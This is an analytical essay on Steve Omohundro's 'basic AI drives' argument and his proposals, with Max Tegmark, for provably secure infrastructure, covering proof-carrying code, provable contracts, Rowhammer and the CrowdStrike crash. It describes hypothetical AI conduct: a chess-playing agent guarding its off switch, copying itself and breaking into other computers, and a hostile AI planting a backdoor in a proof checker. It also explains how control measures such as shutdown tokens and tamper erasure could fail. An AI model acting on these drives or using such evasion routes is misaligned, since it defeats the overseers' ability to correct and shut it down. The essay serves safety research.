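# Steve Omohundro on AI-enabled cyberattacks and provably secure infrastructure

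## Omohundro's earlier work and what it means to prove software secure (to mid-2023)

Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher who argues that powerful AI systems will find and exploit flaws throughout today's software, hardware and institutions. He thinks training those systems to behave well is too weak a defence. He proposes rebuilding the infrastructure so that mathematical proof rules out the attacks, whatever the AI is trying to do.

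Omohundro earned a doctorate in physics at Berkeley and then taught computer science at the University of Illinois. In *Scientific Contributions*, he lists StarLisp, a language for an early massively parallel computer, along with the programming language Sather, the three-dimensional graphics in Mathematica, and several machine-learning systems, including one that learned to read lips. He recalled in *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015) that in 1977 he studied with John McCarthy, the creator of Lisp, and worked on proving properties of programs. By 2021 he was a research scientist at Facebook.

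### The basic AI drives

Omohundro made his best-known argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted in 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it has more resources, has extra copies of itself and cannot be shut down. He called the tendencies to seek these advantages "drives", meaning only that a system will show them unless its designers build in something to counteract them.

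Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, uses the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot cannot win any more games once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if nobody programmed it to defend itself. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it expects to win 10,000 more games and that guarding its switch would mean winning ten fewer. Guarding the switch then increases its expected wins if the chance of a shutdown is above one in a thousand. For the same reason, the robot has reason to seek a faster computer and a second copy running somewhere else, and to resist anyone who wants it to play checkers as well.

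The robot would play better chess if it could use other people's computers, so breaking into them would also be useful to it. Omohundro did not expect containment to help much, since such a system would "treat any barriers as problems to solve". The amount of harm would then depend heavily on how easily the surrounding machines could be broken into.

Many people rejected the argument. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program searches only over chess moves and that its goal has no meaning outside that search space, so more computing power would never lead it to consider burglary. This is true of chess programs, but not of the systems Omohundro had in mind. He defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by acting in the world, and the theorems in his slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) explicitly assume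 that the system scores states of its environment and that its actions there are effective. The disagreement is really about which machines people will build, because the search space of an AI agent with a command line and an internet connection includes other people's computers.

Another weakness is that no real system can do the full calculation. According to the same slides, choosing the best action over N time steps takes around N × S^N × A^N operations, where S is the number of possible sensations and A the number of possible actions. With ten of each and ten steps, that is 10^21 operations. Omohundro answers that designers have good reason to approximate the ideal, and that the drives appear as the approximation improves. The drives are therefore a prediction about increasingly capable agents, and the theorems do not establish how strongly any particular agent will show them.

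### Why accidents and attacks differ

In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), Omohundro judged that the world's computers would be vulnerable to systems that had the drives. One excerpt from that paper, *Today's infrastructure is vulnerable* (2013), starts with accidents. In 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket worth $500 million exploded because its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. In 2000, miscalculated radiation doses injured 28 cancer patients in Panama, at least eight of whom died.

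Better development and testing reduce the number of bugs like these. Omohundro wrote that security breaches are harder to prevent because attackers are looking for flaws. A fault triggered by one input in a trillion hardly matters when inputs are random, but it becomes a serious problem when an attacker can choose the input. He then argued that autonomous systems might discover subtler security holes than human attackers do, a claim his later work builds on. In 2013 this was a forecast. The disasters he listed showed that software was faulty, but none involved an attacker, human or AI.

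A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, hardware or a procedure that lets someone make a system do what its owners forbid. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the system's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists when the attack comes.

### Proving one small program secure

Suppose a program holds a list of ten items and returns the item at whatever position a user requests. C does not automatically check that the position exists. If a user asks for item 5,000, the program works out where that item would sit in memory and returns whatever is there, which could be someone else's password. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the request for item 5,000 is the exploit. In 2014, researchers found a flaw of this general kind, called Heartbleed, in software that encrypted much of the web's traffic.

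A *formal specification* is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For this program, it can be one line: 1 ≤ i ≤ n whenever the program reads position i. An added instruction can repair the program by checking whether i is in this range and returning an error if it isn't. The proof that the repaired program meets its specification has two cases.

- If i passes the comparison, then 1 ≤ i ≤ n holds at that moment. Nothing changes i or n before the read, so it still holds when the read happens.
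- If i fails the comparison, the program returns an error and reads nothing, so it cannot read outside the list.

Every possible i falls into one case or the other, and that is the whole proof. (*Formal verification* is this activity on a larger scale: proving mathematically that a model of a system meets its formal specification.)

The proof depends on the assumption that "nothing changes i or n". If another program can shorten the list between the comparison and the read, the proof doesn't apply to the system that is running. Programmers call this a race condition, and one in an alarm system caused the 2003 blackout that hit 50 million people in North America. A security proof therefore needs an *adversary model*, a statement of what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Here the attacker may send any i but cannot tamper with the list, the program or the memory chips. Some attacks on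 memory chips break this assumption.

The specification is also limited. It restricts only where the program may read, so a program that answers every request with an error satisfies it.

### Testing against proof

The two-case proof covers every value of i, which testing cannot do in practice. If i is a 64-bit number, it has 2^64 possible values, about 1.8 × 10^19, and testing a billion per second would take about 585 years. Real programs take many such inputs, so testers check only a sample, and an attacker can search for flaws among the values they did not test.

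Some practical evidence supports this. The seL4 project, which maintains a formally verified operating-system kernel, cites an experiment on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Researchers ran compilers on many random programs and looked for wrong translations. As of early 2011, they had found such errors in every compiler they tested except CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, which they had tested for about six years of processor time. The seL4 developers still run their own tests, partly on code that their proof assumes behaves correctly.

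Finding a proof is hard because it means searching a huge number of candidates. With ten plausible moves at each of fifty steps, there are 10^50 candidate proofs, nearly all of them useless. Checking a finished proof only requires confirming that each of its fifty steps follows from a fixed list of rules. A *proof checker* is a small program that does this. Quanta Magazine (2016) quotes Bryan Parno, then a researcher at Microsoft, as saying that the method is to write down a formula for what the program does, then let a checker confirm it.

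In Omohundro's view, this gap between finding and checking proofs makes the scheme usable against something cleverer than its operators. In the 2013 posts that include *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro notes that proof checkers are short enough for people to inspect by hand. The source of a proof then doesn't matter, because the checker would reject a false step even if a hostile superintelligence supplied the proof.

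He also saw that a correct proof can miss a security flaw. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had described a doctored compiler that inserts a back door into Unix and adds the same malicious code to the compiler whenever someone recompiles it. None of this code appears in the source, so a proof about the source code would succeed even though the back door remained. Omohundro concluded that proofs have to cover every level of a system, down to the hardware. "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on," he wrote, and his example was an attack in which one virtual machine stole a cryptographic key from a supposedly separate one by watching their shared processor's instruction cache.

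### From Turing to seL4

The technique is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. In a 1949 talk in Cambridge, "Checking a Large Routine", Alan Turing proved that a short program correctly computed factorials on a machine that could not multiply. He stated what must be true at various points in the program, so that a reader could check each part separately, and gave a separate argument that the program eventually stops.

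Sixty years passed before anyone did this for a complete general-purpose operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program may touch. Attempts went back to the 1970s, as Klein, in *Correct OS kernel?*, recounts in announcing the finished proof. The kernel was seL4, and Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, gives the figures:

| | seL4 |
|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code |
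| Part covered by the original proof | 7,500 lines of C |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages |
| Labour, including design and coding | about 25 person-years |

That is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C, and 300 verified lines per person-year. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, and at the same rate, 30 million lines would take 100,000 person-years. The comparison is crude, since much of seL4's labour went into tools that others can reuse, but it shows the scale of the problem. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes two later proofs by the team. One shows that the machine code matches the C, which protects this one kernel against Thompson's trick, and the other shows that the kernel enforces its access rules.

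In *Logic for Safety*, Omohundro (2015) gave a harsher explanation for why such work stayed rare, blaming "sloppiness in the discipline" and programmers' poor training. He argued that a decent programmer has an argument for why the program works, and that if the argument is correct, logic can express it and a computer can check it. Critics of formal methods often cite Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any logical system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and Turing, who showed in 1936 that some properties of some programs cannot be proved. Omohundro replied that engineers never need those contrived cases.

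The reply to Gödel is sound, because an engineer can choose a program that comes with a proof without having to settle the question for every possible program. The diagnosis of sloppiness is less convincing. The seL4 team was careful and still needed 25 person-years for a program of under 10,000 lines. The effort required seems to explain most of the gap, and more discipline would not have removed it.

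### Scaffolding, smart contracts and the 2023 talk

Omohundro planned to have AI do the laborious work of writing the proofs, but that AI might itself be dangerous. He modeled his answer, the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, on how masons support an unfinished stone arch with a wooden form and remove the form once the arch can stand. The 2011 slides already describe the sequence. People first build a limited system, S1, with proved safety properties on ordinary hardware. They use S1 to design better hardware and a less restricted system, S2, with stronger guarantees. S2 then helps design S3, and so on.

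The properties for the early systems are modest: the system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably under stated conditions and improves itself only in permitted ways. Omohundro chose them to block the drives directly, since a system that provably cannot acquire resources cannot act on a drive to acquire them. In 2014 he added that there is reason to expect such limits to hold because mathematics and physics constrain even a superintelligence. In a post that September, he used work by the physicist Seth Lloyd to calculate that the visible universe can have performed at most about 10^122 operations, too few to try every 500-bit key. This protects a cipher only against brute force, since an attacker who finds a flaw in the software around the cipher does not need to guess the key.

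The later steps are much less clear. "Do no harm in a city" is harder to state formally than "use only this hardware", and in 2015 Omohundro deferred specifying systems that engage directly with the world. He also did not yet rely on proof alone. In the 2013 posts, he recommended giving a system goals that favour obeying its constraints, as well as proving the constraints from outside, because a system with a motive to break out will look for places where the model and the physical machine differ.

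Proof limits what a program does, but someone still has to apply those limits to actions in the economy. In *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2014) suggested smart contracts as a natural way to impose legal and safety rules on AI systems, such as securities law on a business that an AI sets up. A smart contract is a program that automatically carries out the terms of an agreement, usually on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement so that no single party can alter it. He also pointed out that a crop-insurance contract depends on whether the weather was bad, so some AI must turn sensor readings into terms the contract can use. A proof about the contract does not cover that step.

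Another difficulty was that smart contracts automatically enforce any mistakes in their code, so they would need proofs of their own. In August 2016 Omohundro listed among recent warnings the first "Decentralized Autonomous Organization", an investment fund run by smart contract, which had lost $56 million to a bug in its code.

On 7 May 2023, Omohundro gave a short talk at a conference at MIT on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), which he summarised in *Provably Safe AGI* (2023). He called existing alignment methods very important but too "soft" to guarantee anything, and asked for provable "guardrails" that would hold against an adversary. Proof had begun to look less laborious because AI had started to find proofs since the scaffolding papers. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search could prove 82.6% of a held-out set of theorems from Metamath, a library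 of computer-checked mathematics, compared with 56.5% for OpenAI's GPT-f in 2020, according to *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Tegmark and Omohundro.

These were theorems that people had already stated and proved, in a well-organized mathematical library. Nobody had yet shown that the same methods could prove an operating system secure, and someone would still have to write the specification. The direction still suited Omohundro's argument well, because finding proofs took most of the effort and checking them had always been easy. The talk sketched a "network of proven contracts" built on such provers. Four months later, he and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark described the parts of that network, including software that carries its own proof and hardware that checks an action against a specification before allowing it.

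## The September 2023 paper with Max Tegmark

The September 2023 paper is titled *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental work. The paper's thesis depends largely on the claim about cyberattacks. Permission settings, off switches and locks on laboratory machines all need software or electronics to enforce them, and an AI that can break into those systems can ignore the limits. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore treat secure infrastructure as a precondition for controlling AI.

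### Why they assume a hostile AI

By 2023, language models could write code, help people reverse-engineer compiled programs, and deceive. Tegmark and Omohundro began their argument by treating these abilities as a lower bound. They expected every AGI to be able to hack systems and break codes as well as the best human hackers of the day. This was an extrapolation, since they gave no measurement of how fast the skill was growing.

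They also expected the skill to reach people who want to do harm. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, someone leaked its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) within a week. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the company's rules no longer apply.

Training a model to behave well doesn't solve this. The usual method is to build a model of which answers people prefer and tune the language model towards them. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 2023 result by Yotam Wolf and colleagues that if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it, adversarial prompts can still bring it out. As with rare software bugs, a low failure rate in ordinary use offers little protection, because an attacker can search for the prompts that work.

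The design therefore has to be safe even if the AI is an enemy. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the only limits on an enemy of unlimited intelligence are that it cannot prove a falsehood or break a law of physics. In *Provable AI Safety*, a talk announcement, Omohundro (2024) called proof and physics "the only two guaranteed principles" for constraining such systems.

I think the step from "training gives no guarantee" to "only proof will do" is too quick.

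Patching, monitoring and keeping machines off the network all reduce risk without guaranteeing anything. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence, and that anyone with another approach should explain how it guarantees success. That demand is reasonable where a single failure would be fatal, but much harder to justify for ordinary computer security, where halving the number of break-ins is worthwhile.

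### One attack and the checks along its path

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their approach with a scenario from a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. A terrorist group uses an AGI to design a deadly virus and plan its manufacture. It hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA and assemble the virus, releases it over a city from AI-controlled drones, and uses social-media bots to spread its message.

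The group first needs computers to run the AGI. In the proposed scheme, the graphics chips (GPUs) in a data centre would be *provably compliant hardware*, meaning hardware with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Here the specification is that the chip runs only *proof-carrying code*: software that arrives with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. George Necula developed the idea in the 1990s for modest properties such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. It works as follows:

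1. The owner of the chip publishes the specification.
2. The supplier sends a program together with a proof.
3. The chip works out, from the program and the specification, exactly which statement needs proving.
4. A proof checker confirms that the proof establishes this statement. If it doesn't, the chip refuses to run the program.

Altering the program on its way to the chip doesn't help an attacker. Either the proof is no longer valid and the chip rejects the program, or the proof is still valid and the altered program meets the specification. The operating system can also keep a record of the proofs it has checked, so checking delays a program only the first time it runs.

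Chip factories would sell only GPUs with these checks, so that the group could not buy an unrestricted one. The AI that designs molecules would have to prove each design safe for humans before releasing it.

If the group obtains a design anyway, it still needs a DNA synthesiser, which a *provable contract* would control. Tegmark and Omohundro use this term for secure hardware that permits an action only after checking that the action meets a formal specification. They describe it as a generalisation of the smart contract from payments to physical devices. The synthesiser would start only with a valid proof of safety, the drones would need one to take off, and the bots would need proof that a human was behind each account.

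These checks differ greatly in difficulty. Existing chips can verify a digital signature on an approved program, and a drone's permitted area is a set of coordinates. But whether a new molecule is "safe for humans" depends on biology, and nobody has written a formal specification for it. The scheme looks most workable when a rule concerns who has authorised an action, and much less workable when the machine must predict the consequences. It also has to be nearly universal, because an old synthesiser without a contract would let the group skip that check.

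An attacker who owns a device can also open it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that the hardware erase its secret keys when its sensors detect tampering. They acknowledge that an attacker could disable the device by triggering the erasure.

Some of their proposed rules are much simpler. A chip could refuse to run a program after an expiry date or outside a permitted location. It could also require a steady supply of short-lived cryptographic tokens, so that the issuer could shut down an AI by withholding them. These rules are easy to state formally, but whoever issues the tokens becomes an obvious target for bribery and blackmail. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves see this danger in giving small groups too much power. They suggest "provable meta-contracts", which restrict how anyone may change other contracts, for example by requiring a vote. A vote spreads the authority over more people, though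 an AI could try to manipulate the voters too.

### What an untrusted AI may write

Tegmark and Omohundro would let an untrusted AI write both the program and its proof, but never the proof checker. A sound checker catches a false step no matter who wrote it. But a hostile AI could add one line to the checker that accepts any proof containing a certain phrase. Nothing would catch the change, and every later guarantee would be worthless. People therefore have to write and understand the checker, which is practical because the one for Metamath has only about 300 lines of Python.

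Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to get better at finding proofs partly because it could shorten the search by guessing an intermediate step. If the number of candidates doubles with each step, a 100-step proof has 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30. An AI that correctly guesses the halfway point can search for two 50-step proofs instead, which have 2^50 + 2^50 candidates, or about 2 × 10^15. A wrong guess wastes time, but the proof checker would still reject a false proof.

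The specification is harder to protect. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to control it, with AI helping to make sure it covers everything. Suppose the AI drafts 500 pages of formal rules for an aircraft and leaves out one that matters. The proof would still pass, because the checker only compares the program with the rules it receives. People can catch such an omission in a specification of a few lines, but probably not in one of 500 pages.

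### The four near-term targets

This is a good reason to start with short rules. Tegmark and Omohundro list four areas where they think proof could help before anyone knows how to formalise "don't harm humans".

The first is access to computers, where they want a proof that nobody can get in without valid credentials. They cite Heartbleed and a 2014 flaw in bash, a widely used command-line program, as evidence of the need. (They place Heartbleed in SSH, a remote-login program, but it was in OpenSSL, a separate encryption library.) They also want to secure blockchains so that AI cannot steal cryptocurrency on a massive scale, and note that work on verifying Ethereum had progressed but was incomplete. For privacy, they include the systems around encrypted messaging, such as password resets and moving an account to a new phone.

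The last area is critical infrastructure, where the proof has to cover each system and the connections between systems. Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories come first, followed by GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000", as an example of how poorly such infrastructure has been secured. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, made this claim public in 2004. The US Air Force disputed it in 2014, telling Congress that eight zeros had never been the code for enabling a Minuteman missile. The paper's only source for the claim is Global Zero, a disarmament group that Blair co-founded.

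Even if Blair was right, the example is weak support for the case for proof, because a lock that had been proven correct would still open for anyone who typed eight zeros.

### Does a missing proof mean there is a flaw?

The paper's strongest claim is that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. Tegmark and Omohundro derive this from Gödel's completeness theorem, not his incompleteness theorem. The completeness theorem applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, where any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They add that even the largest computers have only finitely many states.

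For a single finite machine with a complete description, the claim is correct and can be proved without appealing to Gödel. The proof starts with a list containing only the machine's initial state, then repeatedly adds every state an attacker can reach in one step from a state on the list, until no new states appear. If the finished list contains a forbidden state, the steps leading to it are an attack; otherwise, the list is a proof of safety.

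Failing to find a proof does not show that a system is flawed. Proving a system safe by listing all its possible states is usually impossible, because even a machine with 51 bytes of memory has more states than the 10^122 operations that Omohundro had calculated as the limit for the visible universe. Much shorter proofs often exist, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time.

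Part of that argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that a statement can be true of every finite structure and still have no proof in a given formal system. Finiteness therefore helps Tegmark and Omohundro prove properties of one fixed machine, but not of machines of every size. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro responds to such limits much as he did in 2015, arguing that engineers can design systems so that proofs are feasible. This works for new systems, but it is little help in determining whether an existing system without a proof has a flaw.

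An attacker also might not be able to find the flaw in time. For example, someone could open a lock with a 128-bit key by guessing the key, but trying every possibility at a trillion guesses per second would take about 10^19 years. Cryptographers usually prove only that an attacker with limited computing power has a tiny chance of success, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Provable contracts would check digital signatures, and nobody has proved that the problem behind those signatures is hard. Forging a signature is therefore not "provably impossible" in the sense that the paper's argument requires.

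The physical device may also differ from the model. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that a proof moves the problem to whether the model matches the world, and that question became the main dispute of 2024.

Omohundro later words his claim more carefully. In the LessWrong comments, he writes that systems built without security proofs "will likely have vulnerabilities", and that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. The weaker claim about vulnerabilities is much easier to defend, because people have been finding flaws in unproved software for decades. The completeness theorem adds little to that evidence.

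### Stolen passwords and the seven properties

Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. One version would require the user to present a valid credential before the computer opens a session. If an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password and logs in with it, the credential is valid, so the computer still meets its specification and the proof remains correct.

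The paper cites such a case from August 2022, when attackers tricked employees of Twilio, which handled phone-number verification for the messaging app Signal, into giving up their credentials. This exposed about 1,900 Signal users to the risk that someone else would register their numbers, although the attackers had not broken Signal's encryption. A stricter specification could require a physical security key as well as a password, which would stop many such attacks. But the computer could still check only indirect signs that the account's owner is acting freely.

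Early readers of the paper raised the wider problem that safety properties are hard to formalise. Omohundro replied that coarse "guardrails" have fairly simple specifications that engineers can reuse, and listed seven properties that all software should have:

- no memory leaks (failures to release memory that the program no longer needs)
- no reads or writes outside the permitted memory
- no race conditions
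- no type violations
- no buffer overflows (writing more data into a block of memory than it can hold)
- no exposure of private information
- no infinite loops

He proposed a shared "metaspec" containing these rules, which most AI systems that write code would have to prove their programs satisfy. This suits memory errors well, because they have caused many serious vulnerabilities and can be defined in much the same way for every program. It is less complete for private information, because someone still has to specify what is private and who may see it. A password manager, for example, has to show a password to its owner. The rule about infinite loops also needs adjusting, since a web server is supposed to keep running. A useful rule would require it to finish each request.

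None of the seven would stop the attacker with the stolen password. Omohundro believes coarse constraints are enough to prevent existentially bad outcomes, with subtler rules to follow. That may be right for a rule such as "this chip runs only approved programs", but the list doesn't show that it's right for the rest of the infrastructure.

### Tegmark's emphasis and Omohundro's

The paper combines two projects that Tegmark and Omohundro have since stressed to different degrees. Tegmark is mainly interested in replacing neural networks. The paper predicts that powerful AI systems in use will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of neural networks are too messy to verify easily. Developers would use networks to learn a skill, then extract what they learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof.

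Tegmark (2023) gave a small example in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that December. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool extracted the network's method as Python code. They then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Addition is an unusually favourable case because everyone knows exactly what the right answer is, while a skill such as translating French has no comparable specification. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger share of their knowledge as code.

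Another problem with extraction is that someone must first train and run the network on chips that are supposed to run only proved programs. One solution would be to restrict where the network can send its output, without trying to prove what it computes.

In the LessWrong comments, Omohundro describes his focus as making infrastructure safe against AI attacks, and says it may not be fruitful to try bounding the behaviour of complex neural networks. Under his approach, the AI can stay a black box as long as it supplies a program or control policy with a proof before anything dangerous happens. On StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, he argued for hardware controls because people had already downloaded open models in huge numbers. When a host suggested this meant asking an AI to design its own prison cell, he agreed and said proof would guard against a hidden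 back door.

The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (6 October 2023) has a similar balance. According to its timestamps, it spends about 19 minutes on provable contracts and tamper-proof hardware, and between five and six on "digital neuroscience", the study of what networks have learned. The difference matters because Omohundro's project could succeed without Tegmark's. A proof that a DNA synthesiser obeys its access rules would be just as useful even if nobody learns to extract code from large networks.

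### The submission to CISA

On 19 February 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark founded and leads, responded to a request from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for comments on "secure by design" software, meaning software whose makers build in security from the start. *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024) condenses the paper into its main components and presents them as a technical framework for secure AI.

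The submission describes the cyber threat in more practical terms than the paper does. It warns that AI lowers the skill needed to attack power, water, hospital and financial systems, and that an attacker can do lasting damage before a fix arrives. It also warns that attackers may steal the weights of advanced models, and that defenders may come to rely on AI tools whose behaviour they cannot predict.

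The institute overstates the research by calling it a "proof of concept" for building security into AI systems from the start. Tegmark and Omohundro described an architecture and listed unsolved problems, including provably compliant hardware and reliable sensors. They acknowledged that no AI could yet verify code well enough for their plan.

Most of the institute's recommendations don't depend on proof. It asked CISA to require registration of large training runs, support licences and independent audits for advanced AI, and clarify when developers are liable for cyberattacks that use their systems. The recommendation closest to the paper is for shared formal vocabularies, which engineers in different industries would need to write compatible specifications.

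## The examples of 2024 and the dispute over proofs about real systems

On 10 August 2024, Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, an organiser of AI safety projects, published *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a plan for putting the 2023 paper's ideas into practice. They called today's infrastructure "riddled with flaws and security holes" and wrote that its defences barely hold off human attackers. They expected AI to make attackers much more capable and doubted that anyone could keep the tools from spreading. Any group can release a model's weights on a file-sharing network, and in July Meta had openly released Llama 3.1 405B, which they considered comparable to the best closed models.

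They also expected society to act only after a disaster. An AI attack that brought down the power grid or the financial system would create sudden demand for secure infrastructure, so they wanted a plan to be ready. At the time, a prediction market gave a 29% chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026. Their 14 project ideas include a library of reusable specifications, translators between formal languages and small demonstrations such as a provably secure camera system. They advised against large efforts to build systems with the tools of 2024, because they expected AI to make that work much easier within about two years. Waiting would save effort if the forecast was right, but it left critics with no working system to examine, and the argument that year was mostly about examples.

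### Rowhammer

Omohundro's most detailed example is Rowhammer, an attack on DRAM, the main memory in most computers. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks, so the chip refreshes every row of cells, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. To read a row, the chip opens it electrically, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. One disturbance is harmless, but thousands of them between two refreshes can change a bit in a neighbouring row. *PVAC* (2026) explains that engineers call the row the attacker keeps opening the "aggressor" and its neighbours the "victims".

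Suppose an attacker's program repeatedly reads two of its own rows, and the row between them holds the operating system's table of which memory each program may use. If the right bit flips, the program gains write access to the table and can then give itself access to the rest of the machine's memory. Seaborn and Dullien showed in 2015 that Rowhammer could give a program this kind of control, according to *Thunderhammer* (2025).

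A proof about the software does not cover the attack because it is based on a model in which a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it. The attacker's program reads only memory it is allowed to read, so it could pass the rule against out-of-bounds access on Omohundro's list of seven properties.

Omohundro would ideally replace the chips with ones that provably behave as the digital model says. Since so many flawed chips are already in use, he proposes another remedy for those:

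1. Build a formal model of the electrical effect.
2. Use it to describe every pattern of memory access that can flip a bit.
3. Have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns.

He doubts that any other technique could work. But rewriting programs one at a time isn't enough, because disturbances from different aggressor rows add up. Suppose a victim row can withstand 10,000 disturbances between refreshes. Two programs that each cause 6,000 would be safe separately but would flip a bit if run together. Either the proof has to cover everything that shares the memory, or the machine has to enforce a limit on the disturbances each program causes. The machine must also refuse to run unproved programs, since attackers won't submit theirs to be rewritten.

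Some of the accesses come from plugged-in devices rather than from programs on the processor. *Thunderhammer* describes bit flips caused through PCIe slots and Thunderbolt ports, which let such devices reach memory. Rewriting all the software on the computer would not constrain them.

Omohundro was right that attackers kept finding ways around the defences. Memory chips use trackers to try to spot aggressor rows and refresh their neighbours early, but according to *Loaded Dice* (2026), these trackers typically have only 4 to 28 entries per bank of memory, and researchers have bypassed them on DDR4 and the newer DDR5. *ρHammer* (2025) used prefetching, which fetches data before a program needs it, to revive the attack on newer processors. The 2026 attacks listed in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) include Phoenix, on DDR5, and GPUBreach, which gains extra privileges on graphics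 chips, the chips that Tegmark and Omohundro most wanted to make provably compliant.

The physical model that the remedy needs is also unfinished. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* attempts to close the gap between measurements of the effect and models of the device. *PVAC* proposes a simpler approach that may need much less physics. The chip would count the disturbances to each victim row and refresh the row before the count reaches a dangerous level. A proof that the counter works would be fairly short, but it would still depend on knowing the dangerous level, which engineers find by measurement and which varies with the attack pattern and the stored data.

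### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Omohundro put the cost at $5 billion and cited the crash as a disaster that had happened even without AI. Loukides (2024), in *Radar Trends to Watch*, remarked that there is no real difference between a hostile attack and a bug that disables your infrastructure. The damage is the same either way, but Omohundro's case for proof depends on the difference between accidents and attacks.

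CrowdStrike's program uses small files of rules to recognise suspicious behaviour. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the rule format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read a 21st value and the tests passed. The new rules required one, so the program read past the end of its list. Because the program runs inside the Windows kernel, the error crashed Windows.

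This is the same error as in the earlier ten-item list, with n = 20 and i = 21. Anyone trying to prove 1 ≤ i ≤ n for every possible rule file would have got stuck at that read and found the flaw. But if engineers had verified only the part that interprets the rules, assuming it always receives 21 values, the proof would have succeeded and missed the flaw. The error would have appeared only when someone tried to prove that the rest of the program met that assumption.

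Much simpler measures than proof would also have prevented or limited the damage. CrowdStrike afterwards added a check on the length of the list and began releasing such updates in stages, so that a faulty one would reach fewer machines. The case is good evidence that a small error in widely used software can do enormous damage, but it only weakly supports the claim that proof is the only way to prevent it.

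### Chips, votes, locks and cars

Sinkclose, one of Omohundro's briefer examples, is a flaw in AMD processors that dates back to 2006. It lets an attacker who already controls the operating system hide code beneath it, where reinstalling the system may not remove it. Omohundro cited it to show that chips can still be vulnerable even when their makers use formal methods. The flaw is in the chip's logic, not the physics of its transistors, so it's a better candidate for proof than Rowhammer.

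The same month, Politico reported that hackers had found vulnerabilities in voting machines, but that there was too little time to fix them. Omohundro pointed out that people had been trying to secure these machines for decades.

A bump key is a filed-down key that lets someone with no skill open many front-door locks by tapping it with a mallet. It works because the part of the lock that touches the key also checks whether the key is right. Omohundro would use separate parts for these two jobs, so that nothing an attacker can reach reveals the correct pattern.

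He listed ten crimes that someone could commit by hijacking self-driving cars, including murder for hire, extortion and blocking roads, but gave no real cases. He wanted to show that a safety analysis covering only accidents would leave out people who profit from a crash.

### Estimates and guarantees

By this time the 2023 proposal belonged to a larger programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined a family of approaches, each with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the AI's actions meet the specification according to the model. Omohundro, Tegmark and Goldhaber were among the paper's 17 authors. For a delivery drone, the model might cover its motors and winds of up to 15 metres per second, and the specification might require it to stay above a certain field. The verifier would then have to prove that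 the drone stays there in every wind the model covers, but the proof would not apply to stronger winds.

Ten days after Goldhaber and Omohundro published their plan, Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that this kind of gap is unavoidable. Proofs apply to symbols, and models of physical systems estimate how those systems will behave. No engineered system, he wrote, has the kind of guarantee the programme promises.

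One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its landing software but had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

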